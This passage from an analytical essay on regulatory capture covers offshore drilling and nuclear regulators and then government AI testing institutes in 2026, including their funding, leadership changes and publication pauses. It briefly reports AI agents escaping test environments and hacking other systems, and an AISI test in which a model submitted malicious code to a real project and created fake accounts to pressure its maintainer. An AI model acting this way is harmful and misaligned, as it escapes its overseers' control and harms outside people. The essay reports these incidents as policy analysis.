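The commissioners warned against blaming MMS alone. They found that the industry, members of Congress and several administrations had resisted or failed to support stricter rules and more funding. For example, companies had fought an MMS plan to collect more information about warning signs of accidents, and in 2003 the White House opposed it too.

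Industry had access to the people who set energy policy. In 2001 Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force consulted 20 oil and gas companies and three dozen energy trade associations. Representatives of 13 environmental groups met once with its director before the task force finished its work.

But politicians had other reasons to support drilling. In *Reform in Real Time*, Carrigan treats the shift in political preferences toward oil and gas as central to understanding MMS. When gasoline prices passed $4 a gallon in 2008, President Bush and Congress both ended long-standing bans on drilling off much of the coast. On March 31, 2010, three weeks before the explosion, President Obama proposed opening more areas. If voters wanted cheap fuel and their representatives told MMS to help provide it, then MMS was obeying its superiors, which is not capture even if the policy was bad.

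The industry sometimes wanted a stronger agency. In November 2010, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching Government*, the American Petroleum Institute and five other industry associations asked Congress to give MMS's successor more money. Before the spill, a staff shortage had mostly meant fewer inspections, but new safety rules had since given the agency more to check before it could issue permits, so a shortage now delayed companies.

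### Gifts and job offers

In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that about a third of the staff in a Denver MMS program had accepted gifts from oil and gas companies. This is the best-known evidence against MMS, but these employees sold oil and gas that companies had handed over in place of cash royalties, and did not inspect rigs.

A second report, from May 2010, concerned safety inspectors in Lake Charles, Louisiana. Some had accepted hunting trips, fishing trips and football tickets. One had inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job with it. Most of the gifts came before 2007, when MMS fired a regional supervisor for accepting a gift.

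This is clear evidence of misconduct, but it has little bearing on the Macondo well, which a different office oversaw. The investigators also examined 556 files to check a claim that inspectors had let companies fill in their own inspection forms, but could not confirm it.

The acting inspector general, Mary Kendall, worried most about how easily people moved between government and industry. Some of the inspectors and company employees who exchanged gifts had known each other since childhood. According to the Ecological Society of America, Elizabeth Birnbaum, who directed MMS until May 2010, made a similar point and suggested rotating inspectors and creating barriers between the agency's functions. But neither Kendall nor Birnbaum showed that inspectors with friends on a platform reported fewer violations there.

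### Breaking up MMS

Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the breakup of MMS in May 2010, before the commission began its work. The department moved revenue collection into a separate office that October. A year later it divided the rest between the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which handled leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement. *The BP Oil Spill Recovery Effort* (2011), a staff report from the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, criticized the breakup as hurried.

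ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions* reports that the commission wanted to go further, and that its leading recommendation was a safety agency completely separate from leasing. The commission also wanted its director to have technical expertise and a fixed term that would outlast a president's. The new safety bureau did not get this protection, and its director answered to the same assistant secretary as the head of the leasing bureau.

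If Carrigan is right that MMS was doing what politicians wanted, then separating its functions treats the wrong problem. More money and staff address the lack of capacity more directly. The bureau's first director, Michael Bromwich, sought 200 more inspectors, according to Government Executive's *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010), and the administration asked Congress for another $100 million. But in 2016 Congress's audit office found that the safety bureau had made little progress improving its investigations and enforcement, and still used some pre-spill procedures.

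The rules have also changed with the party in power. The Obama administration tightened the requirements for controlling wells in 2016, the first Trump administration loosened them in 2019, and the Biden administration restored some of them in 2023. The breakup rests on Salazar's order, so a later secretary can recombine the bureaus by signing another one. Brian had urged Congress to write the separation into law, but Congress never did.

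### Japan's new regulator

Japan made larger legal changes. In September 2012 the Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced both old regulators, and the government placed it under the environment ministry instead of METI. Rules that took effect in July 2013 require old reactors to meet new standards, which removed one of NISA's main excuses.

The law that created the authority also restricts its staff from transferring to the parts of government that promote nuclear power, though it allowed exceptions for the first five years. An official who cannot go back to promoting nuclear power has less reason to avoid upsetting the people who do. The rule does not cover jobs at electricity companies. Fewer experienced officials may want to join the authority because of the restriction.

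In 2018 Kurokawa and Ninomiya called the changes "cosmetic". They complained that parliament had done little to monitor the new regulator, and that the lower house had invited the commission's members to speak at only one hearing. They also cited a 2016 review for the International Atomic Energy Agency. Philippe Jamet, who led the review, said that inspectors "should be allowed to go where they want". Japan has since changed its law, and in 2020 it began a new system that gives inspectors free access to plants.

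Later decisions suggest that the authority is more willing than NISA to inconvenience companies. In 2021 it effectively barred TEPCO from restarting its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant because of security failures, and kept the ban for more than two and a half years. In 2024 it rejected a restart for the first time, at the Tsuruga plant, because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the reactor. In January 2026 it halted its review of the Hamaoka plant after the owner, Chubu Electric, disclosed that it might have selected earthquake data improperly. The same month, TEPCO restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the company's first restart since the accident.

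The Hamaoka case also shows how much the authority still depends on companies for data, since it had accepted Chubu Electric's estimate of the earthquake risk before an outsider alerted it to the problem. The government has also taken back one of the authority's powers. After the accident, the reactor safety law limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one possible extension of 20 years. A 2023 law moved that limit into legislation administered by METI, the ministry that promotes nuclear power, and lets companies exclude some of the years their reactors spent shut down. The authority's commissioners accepted the change by four votes to one. They still have to approve the safety of aging reactors, but METI now decides how long a reactor that passes those checks may run.

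## What pressures have government AI testing institutes faced?

The government institutes that test advanced AI models are much younger than the nuclear and offshore regulators, and no disaster inquiry has made their records public. Outsiders know about the pressures on them mostly from journalists' unnamed sources, letters from members of Congress and the institutes' own publications. Most of the contested events happened in 2026, and officials have explained only some of them.

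### Two testers and a regulator

Britain set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023. Its staff study what a new model can do and how people might misuse it, for example to break into computer networks. They try to do this before the developer releases the model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI cannot legally demand a model and relies on developers' goodwill. Only new legislation could change that.

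The American institute also dates from November 2023, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the 2025 change, he complained that national security had long been used as a cover for censorship and regulation, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026).

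CAISI's tests are voluntary too. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with safeguards weakened or removed, so that evaluators could see everything the models could do.

The center also has a promotional role. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as the industry's main point of contact in the government. One of its tasks is to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. CAISSI tests American models for dangers and also defends their makers abroad, although its tests do not bind those makers.

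Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund, for a 2026 total of about $15 million. By its count, AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. Both comparisons imply that AISI's budget is between $80 million and $90 million.

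The EU's AI Office is a regulator within the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their developers, as The Next Web reported that month. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could owe up to €600 million.

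The Commission has had little time to use these powers. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over such testing because the AI Act exempts research.

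### Seventeen days without new models

On September 24, 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity.

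A senior official told Politico that the administration did this with every new frontier model "because they're American companies". The aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The concern is reasonable because a model that is good at finding software flaws could find them in American government networks. It explains why the US wanted to go first, but not why a close ally's testers could not work at the same time.

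Anthropic appears to have complied. It had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI, saying that only certain US organizations could use the model and that Anthropic was working with the government to widen access. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic did not submit a model on two occasions within a month. OpenAI declined to comment.

The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had reversed the request, 17 days after it became public. Neither the White House nor the companies immediately commented, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), so the reason is unclear.

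None of these reports suggests that the developers asked for the restriction. Because AISI depends on developers giving it access voluntarily, a foreign government could interrupt its work by asking two companies to stop cooperating.

### Has AISI gone easy on developers?

An institute that needs a company's permission to test its next model has a reason to soften its findings about the current one. AISI has nevertheless published findings about named models from the companies it depends on. It reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was among the strongest models it had tested on hacking tasks, and the second to complete one of its simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI also wrote in another analysis that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview had shown some of the largest jumps in hacking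 ability since its testing began. Developers might not mind such findings much, because they also advertise the model's capabilities.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which AISI published in October 2026, describes an unflattering episode from that July. During a test, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 internet access and turned off the model's safeguards against hacking. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. AISI says no harm resulted. It then replayed the scenario and found that the model attacked just as often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person.

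This is good evidence that AISI will publish bad news about a developer whose cooperation it needs. But the attack had reached a real project, so outsiders might have learned of it anyway. AISI also had to explain its own part in the incident. Anthropic did not try to play the matter down, and in its own assessment called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

AISI also reports weaknesses to developers privately. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say it has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. Developers publish a document called a system card with each major model. Transformer found that the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with finding none.

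These reports show that AISI is competent and does not simply approve what it receives. They are weaker evidence of independence, because a developer usually wants to learn about a flaw before hackers do. A finding that gave the developer reason to delay a profitable release would be a harder test of AISI's independence. Outsiders can't tell how often AISI has made such a finding, or whether it has ever softened one.

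### A director removed in April

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI. Within days the department replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term.

Accounts of Burns's departure differ. Mitchell reports that Burns was still completing the hiring process, and that a department official thanked him but said the department had decided to move in a different direction. A spokesman said Fall brought the scientific leadership the center needed. According to Transformer, the White House stepped in to remove Burns four days into his tenure, partly because the White House was hostile toward Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defense secretary had declared the company a risk to the military's supply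 chain.

A reasonable argument against appointing Burns was that he would have overseen tests of models from his former employers and their rivals. But the department did not give this as its reason, and it could have addressed concerns about conflicts of interest more narrowly, such as by keeping him out of decisions about those companies.

Fall resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). Most reports describe his departure only as a resignation, but in an August letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna wrote that the White House had reportedly ousted both men. He asked why, and called the lack of a leader dangerous (Khanna, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head after Fall left (The Daily Signal, *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns*, 2026), and the center still had no permanent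 head in November (Euronews, *US centre for AI safety left leaderless*, 2026).

### What CAISSI stopped publishing

In May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, Transformer reports. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes the Journal's account.

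The pause was supposed to last while the government carried out an executive order that Trump signed on June 2. The order lets developers voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its wider release. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. The order also requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

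According to the Journal's sources, officials were increasingly worried that people could use advanced models to launch cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. A detailed public report might help someone choose the best model for an attack. Publicly, the White House said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

Members of both parties objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote a letter praising the administration's efforts to secure important systems but asking it to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that the center's reports had warned Americans about security flaws in Chinese models (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

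The center still published some work. On July 17 it released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a Chinese model whose safeguards allowed it to help develop software attacks. Six days later it released NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report with AISI on another Chinese model. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. NIST's publication list also includes an August item on a third Chinese model and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people with dangerous tasks.

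Every assessment on that list since the June order concerns Chinese models. Fear of helping attackers does not fully explain this pattern. Anyone can download these models and remove their safeguards, so a report that one of them helps with hacking is at least as useful to an attacker as a similar report on a model that an American company controls. The government may see more value in warning the public about foreign products. Whatever the reason, American developers benefit when the center publishes their Chinese rivals' weaknesses but not their own.

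Even the reports on Chinese models may have become narrower. In its AI Action Plan, the administration told the center to study whether these models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and to publish the results where appropriate. Khanna cited press reports that the center had stopped publishing this part of its work. American AI companies have no obvious reason to want it to stop, so this fits poorly with the idea that the center publishes whatever suits them.

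### Moving closer to the White House

In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI. A Commerce official said Lutnick had himself invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the center about six months earlier.

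In November two former officials said that the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, critics said that superiors might alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. Neither side cited a case in which anyone had changed a finding.

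The center had little influence before the move. Earlier in 2026 the government blocked foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISSI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but Transformer reports that the tests had little effect on the decision. The outcome depended on a struggle among people the president listened to, including the treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff, a former AI adviser and several business leaders. In June the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) criticized the administration as too open to outside interests.

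But these decisions were hard on two of the largest American developers. An administration that wanted only to please the AI industry would not have kept Anthropic's best models off foreign markets. It might still have wanted to favor some companies at others' expense, though the public record does not show that any rival asked for these restrictions.

### Staff from the companies they test

Few people know how to test the most advanced models, and many of them have worked for the companies that build them. Paul Christiano was CAISSI's head of AI safety when Transformer described the center in July 2026. He used to lead work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. Staff also move from the institutes to these companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, joined Anthropic after leaving the government in 2025.

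AISI also pays less than private companies, though Cavanaugh and Camilleri say it has still attracted excellent technical staff. People who accept lower pay may care a great deal about its mission, but they could also earn much more by leaving. AISI's leaders also have close ties to the British government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 AISI appointed an interim director from GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency.

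These individual careers can't show whether evaluators favor their past or future employers. To find out, researchers would need records of which evaluator worked on which model and what they recommended, like the records from the US patent office. CAISI's employees must follow the general federal ethics rules, which would rarely stop an evaluator from taking a job with a developer.

One accusation of a conflict of interest concerns events before either institute existed. Jason Matheny, a senior White House adviser in 2021 and 2022, used a little-known law to hire staff who later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Matheny and these staff had ties to a nonprofit that a major Anthropic investor had funded. The connection is worth disclosing, but people who worry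 about dangerous AI may support the same policies as Anthropic without intending to help the company.

### Developers on different sides

Before these events, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reported interviews with 17 experts on how AI companies influence policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or steering which problems policymakers think about. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned companies' control of information. The experts mostly feared that capture would leave AI with weak rules or none. These interviews help identify possible channels of influence, but they record experts' beliefs and can't show that any channel changed a decision.

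In 2026, some developers wanted a stronger tester. In early June, days before news of the publication pause, OpenAI called for the government to strengthen CAISSI. According to ABC News, the company asked policymakers for more money and support for the center. This counts against the idea that the whole industry wanted a weak center. But a developer risks little by supporting a tester whose findings are not binding, especially if the alternative is a regulator that can stop a release.

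In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws, and the company promised to rewrite that part because the wording was "not precise enough".

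Two other proposals dealt directly with CAISI. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the center's duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that a House spending ceiling allowed. It would also order a study of whether to move the center out of NIST. A longer draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would authorize $100 million and put the center in charge of licensing private auditors. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. Transformer reports that most Democrats objected to how broadly this draft overrode state laws, which left it almost no chance of passing in that Congress.

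Writing the center's duties into law would make the center harder for an administration to sideline. Some lawmakers have also discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department's main mission is economic growth. Separating the center from that mission would resemble the changes that followed Fukushima and Deepwater Horizon. Moving it might not reduce the White House's control, since the president also appoints the heads of those departments.

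AI companies and investors also funded groups on both sides of the debate over AI rules in the November 2026 midterm elections. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supported Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict AI rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want more safeguards. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Transformer's analysis after the vote, judged that the industry's groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well. But it found little sign that AI had decided many races, so the results reflect which candidates the groups picked more than how much influence their money bought.

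## What do the models predict for AI testing institutes?

In Laffont and Tirole's terms, the government is the principal, the testing institute is the agency and the developer is the firm. If the institute finds a danger in the developer's AI model, the developer may want to hide that fact.

The models differ from AI testing in several ways. The electricity company wanted to hide that its costs were low, while an AI developer wants to hide evidence of danger. When a government learns that costs are low, it saves money and can use the savings to reward the agency. Learning of a danger brings no such savings, and if the institute stays silent, the danger may stay hidden until someone gets hurt.

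The institute's information is also partly soft. A log of an AI model breaking into a test network is hard information, because another laboratory can rerun the test. A judgment that the same model would help a novice make a weapon is much softer. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) shows that the US center was still asking for public comments in November on how to measure that kind of help. If the government paid a large reward for each reported danger, it would get false alarms as well as honest reports.

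AISI and CAISI only advise. Their findings matter if a developer, a minister or a customer acts on them. Laffont and Tirole assume that the principal wants the truth, but a government that promotes its AI industry may prefer not to hear it.

### What silence could be worth

Suppose, using invented numbers, that delaying a new AI model would cost its developer $1 billion, and that a damaging report makes a delay 10 percentage points more likely. The developer's stake in the institute's silence is then the report's expected cost, $100 million. Suppose too that the institute's staff are closely watched and hard to reward, so λ_f is 9 and the developer must spend $10 to give the institute $1 of benefit. The developer can then offer the institute at most $10 million of benefit. The government can match that by making honesty worth $10 million to the institute, which is as much as Congress gives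 CAISI in a year.

| Increase in the chance of a delay | Developer's stake | Benefit that would match it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | $10m | $1m |
| 10 percentage points | $100m | $10m |
| 50 percentage points | $500m | $50m |

A developer can also threaten to withhold its next AI model. If the institute would give up $6 million to avoid that, the government has to make honesty worth $16 million to it instead of $10 million. The threat costs the developer little, so it probably matters more than favors.

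A developer has little at stake when it can fix a problem quickly, so we should expect little pressure on institutes over the vulnerabilities they report privately. Most of the pressure will probably be over dangers that would take months to fix.

### Where pressure should appear

The table implies that developers will put more pressure on evaluators whose reports can block a release. The European Commission can restrict an AI model and AISI cannot, so developers should send more lawyers to the Commission than to AISI, meet with it more often and dispute more of its drafts. If they treat the two alike, the prediction is wrong. The Commission's powers are too new to test this properly, but OpenAI's support for a stronger CAISI, whose findings are not binding, fits the prediction.

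When developers grant access voluntarily, the capture models predict that an institute will soften its wording before it changes its findings. Developers run similar tests themselves, and another institute may test the same AI model, so a false number is easy to catch. But an evaluator who measures a success rate of 40 percent can call it "substantial" or "limited" without lying. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that assessors who need access to future AI models may feel implicit pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardize that access.

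Researchers could test this prediction by comparing drafts with published reports. Summaries that become milder while the numbers stay the same would support it, especially if this happens just before a developer decides whether to grant access to its next AI model. If institutes with a legal right of access soften their summaries just as much, voluntary access is not the cause. AISI's blunt account of Mythos 5's attack on a real project counts somewhat against the prediction.

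A developer may be able to get a favorable report without influencing what evaluators write, by restricting their access or time. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that developers have limited evaluators' access and demanded results at very short notice. Suppose a two-week test would find a certain danger half the time and a three-day test only a fifth of the time. With the shorter deadline, evaluators would miss the danger in another 30 percent of cases, even if they were all honest.

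Interest groups that want to hide the same discovery should reinforce each other. In Laffont and Tirole's example, the firm and the environmentalists wanted to hide different discoveries. A developer and a security agency may want to hide the same one, the developer to protect its sales and the agency to keep attackers from learning of it. Their offers to the institute then add up. If the developer's offer is worth $10 million to the institute and the security agency's goodwill is worth $5 million, the government must make disclosure worth $15 million.

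If this is right, institutes should be least open about findings that both groups dislike, such as the hacking skills of American AI models. They should be more open about Chinese models' hacking skills, which American developers have no reason to hide, and about an American chatbot's habit of flattering its users, which doesn't worry a security agency. CAISI's assessments since June have all been of Chinese models, which fits the prediction about those models, though the government may have had its own reasons for that focus. NIST's release of draft methods in November also fits, because neither group has much reason to suppress a guide that exposes no company's product.

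When an institute's staff are hard to buy, developers should put pressure on the staff's superiors instead. We would then see developers meeting more often with ministers and presidential advisers, and reports changing after they leave the institute. If evaluators who went easy on a developer keep getting jobs there, the pressure is still reaching the staff. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI. This gives developers good reason to lobby the White House, but they would have that reason even if CAISI's staff were easy to buy, because the center does not make these decisions.

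The models also predict that the institutes will become less vigorous as public attention fades, as the railroad commission did. Researchers could test this by comparing each institute's count of critical findings with news coverage over many years. Three years is too short for this comparison. So far the American record suggests the opposite, since CAISI published less in 2026 even as incidents with AI agents drew more attention to the subject. Attention can encourage an institute, but it can also give politicians a reason to take control of it.

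### Does a lack of power protect an institute?

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) suggests that institutes can reduce the risk of capture by leaving regulation to other agencies. The British, American and Japanese institutes all began without regulatory powers, which made it easier for them to cooperate with developers. The table supports part of this argument. The stake is $10 million when a report barely affects a release and $500 million when it often blocks one.

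The usual reply is that an institute without power depends on the companies it tests. Kalkar and colleagues think that independent evaluation is open to capture when it relies on a few developers' goodwill. Araujo and colleagues themselves mention a concern that voluntary cooperation might make governments less interested in effective regulation. They add that an agency with both technical experts and regulatory power might write sounder rules.

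Separating the tester from the regulator may also achieve less than it seems to. The developer's stake in the institute's report depends on how much the report changes the decision, no matter who decides. If a regulator nearly always follows the institute's advice, the developer has as much reason to influence the institute as it would if the institute decided alone. If the regulator ignores the advice, nobody will bother to pressure the institute, but its tests will do little good. A legal right to test would be more useful than separation, because the developer could no longer threaten to withhold access.

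### Two opposite accusations

Some critics say that AI developers weaken oversight. Others say that large developers, or people who worry about AI safety, use oversight to keep rivals out.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common involved influence over public debate, or companies violating or contesting laws on matters such as copyright and privacy. They also say that an EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, which industry helped to draft, grew weaker at each stage until its protections for human rights were optional.

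They acknowledge that their count does not measure how much capture there is. Many of the instances would also not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, since breaking copyright law does not amount to capturing the agency that enforces it.

The AI Now Institute complains in *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* that companies such as Scale AI set or helped to set many of the British and American testing institutes' validation standards. The institutes may have turned to these companies only for their expertise, but it would be capture if a company had steered a test toward something its own product could pass. Yew and Judge (2025) argue more broadly in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that developers use their own safety techniques and evaluation frameworks to gain legal influence.

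David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI czar, made the best-known version of the opposite charge in October 2025. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state rules that he said were hurting start-ups. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Both men had interests at stake, since Sacks came from an industry that invests in start-ups and Clark was defending his own company.

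Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, accepts that the public wants safety rules but argues that powerful organizations could easily use them to enrich themselves unjustly. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists in an old story about alcohol laws. Baptists supported bans on Sunday sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they sold more liquor when the shops were closed. On this account, safety advocates can be sincere and still help large companies.

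Dickinson (2026) applies Olson's logic in *Law Proofing the Future* and expects laws written for a particular technology to protect its largest companies. He would rely mostly on general laws about fraud, injury and contracts. These are harder for one industry to shape, but they mostly apply after the harm has happened, which is a serious weakness if the harm could be catastrophic.

The charge against incumbents can be judged partly by whom a rule burdens. A yearly audit that cost $5 million would take 0.05 percent of revenue from a developer that earns $10 billion, but 10 percent from a start-up that earns $50 million. A rule that covered both would protect the larger company. But Illinois's 2026 law, which requires independent audits from 2028, covers only large developers of advanced AI, according to Kalkar and colleagues. So does the FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress that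 July. Such rules would burden Anthropic and spare most start-ups.

That protection may not last, because a threshold based on an AI model's characteristics covers smaller and smaller firms as the technology advances (Ball 2025, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*). Like the drug regulator in Carpenter's model, an institute could also favor incumbents without being captured, because it can test a familiar developer's sixth AI model faster than a newcomer's first.

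Both accusations can be true of the same company, which might support tests that its rivals will struggle to pass and oppose any power to block its own releases. Evidence for either accusation would have to trace a testing institute's decision to a company's actions. Sacks alleged a motive and Birhane and colleagues cataloged tactics, but neither traced such a decision.

### Designing a better institute

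A legal right of access would probably help AISI and CAISI most. Kalkar and colleagues describe how this could work for private evaluators. Before testing, the evaluator would write down what evidence it needs and why. An oversight body would check that the request was proportionate, and an arbitrator would settle disputes. The evaluator could report "insufficient evidence", so a developer could not get a clean report by withholding information. This would partly solve the problem that "nothing found" may mean nobody was able to look. However, more people would handle trade secrets and could leak them or have them stolen, and disputes would take time in an industry that releases new products every few weeks.

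An institute that publishes by default is harder to silence without anyone noticing. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full report to the developer and the oversight body, and giving the public a short statement of what the evaluator tested, what the result was and what the test could not show. A security agency could then keep the details of an attack secret without hiding that the institute had found a danger. But attackers may learn which AI model to try even from a short statement. *Frontier AI Auditing* also warns that publicity about safety incidents could lead developers to hide more and assessors to soften their conclusions.

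Preset thresholds reduce discretion. For example, a government could decide in advance to delay any AI model that completes 20 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack. Nobody would then have to make that decision a week before a developer's launch date. But developers would lobby over the threshold and the design of the test instead. Thresholds also go out of date. Ball notes that many of the rules meant to identify the most advanced AI models would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from a later stage of training.

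A yes-or-no threshold also gives a developer a huge stake in borderline cases. If completing the twentieth step triggers a delay that costs $1 billion, a report of 19 steps saves the developer $1 billion, although a model that completes 19 steps is hardly any safer than one that completes 20. Graded responses lower that stake. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that regulators could require more tests, more safeguards or further training. If these cost the developer $100 million, $400 million and $1 billion, understating a result by one level saves it at most $600 million, and sometimes only $100 million. However, the developer can then dispute three thresholds instead of one, and a series of small concessions is harder to notice than one large one.

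Secure funding matters because developers could otherwise threaten to withhold money. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body, financed by industry fees, that would accredit private auditors and assign them to developers. The fees would be optional, which is a weakness. A developer that pays $10 million a year would give the clearinghouse $10 million of benefit by staying in the scheme. Delivering the same benefit cost $100 million in the earlier example, so an optional fee makes influence cheaper by removing the waste.

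Kalkar and colleagues would make the fees compulsory. Compulsory fees fund the board that oversees American auditors, and companies that don't pay face legal action. Such fees are safer, but they require a law, and the evaluator's income would still rise and fall with the industry.

Hiring rules are difficult because so few people can do the work. Kalkar and colleagues would bar evaluators from assessing a company in which they or their immediate family own shares, and would stop evaluation firms from selling advice to the companies they assess. These rules would miss some ties, such as a spouse's seat on a company's board. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes criticism of METR, a private evaluator that investigated a security incident involving OpenAI. One of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.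 METR says that he joined after the investigation ended and that it takes no money from leading developers. A rule broad enough to cover every friendship and former job, however, might disqualify everyone who can run the tests.

None of this fully protects an institute inside the government from a president who can dismiss its head. The Federation of American Scientists cites the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* as one reason to have private auditors do the testing under federal oversight. Ball also prefers private bodies, partly because he distrusts a single central regulator. He would let several government-approved certifiers compete, and would shield developers who join the scheme from some lawsuits over misuse of their products.

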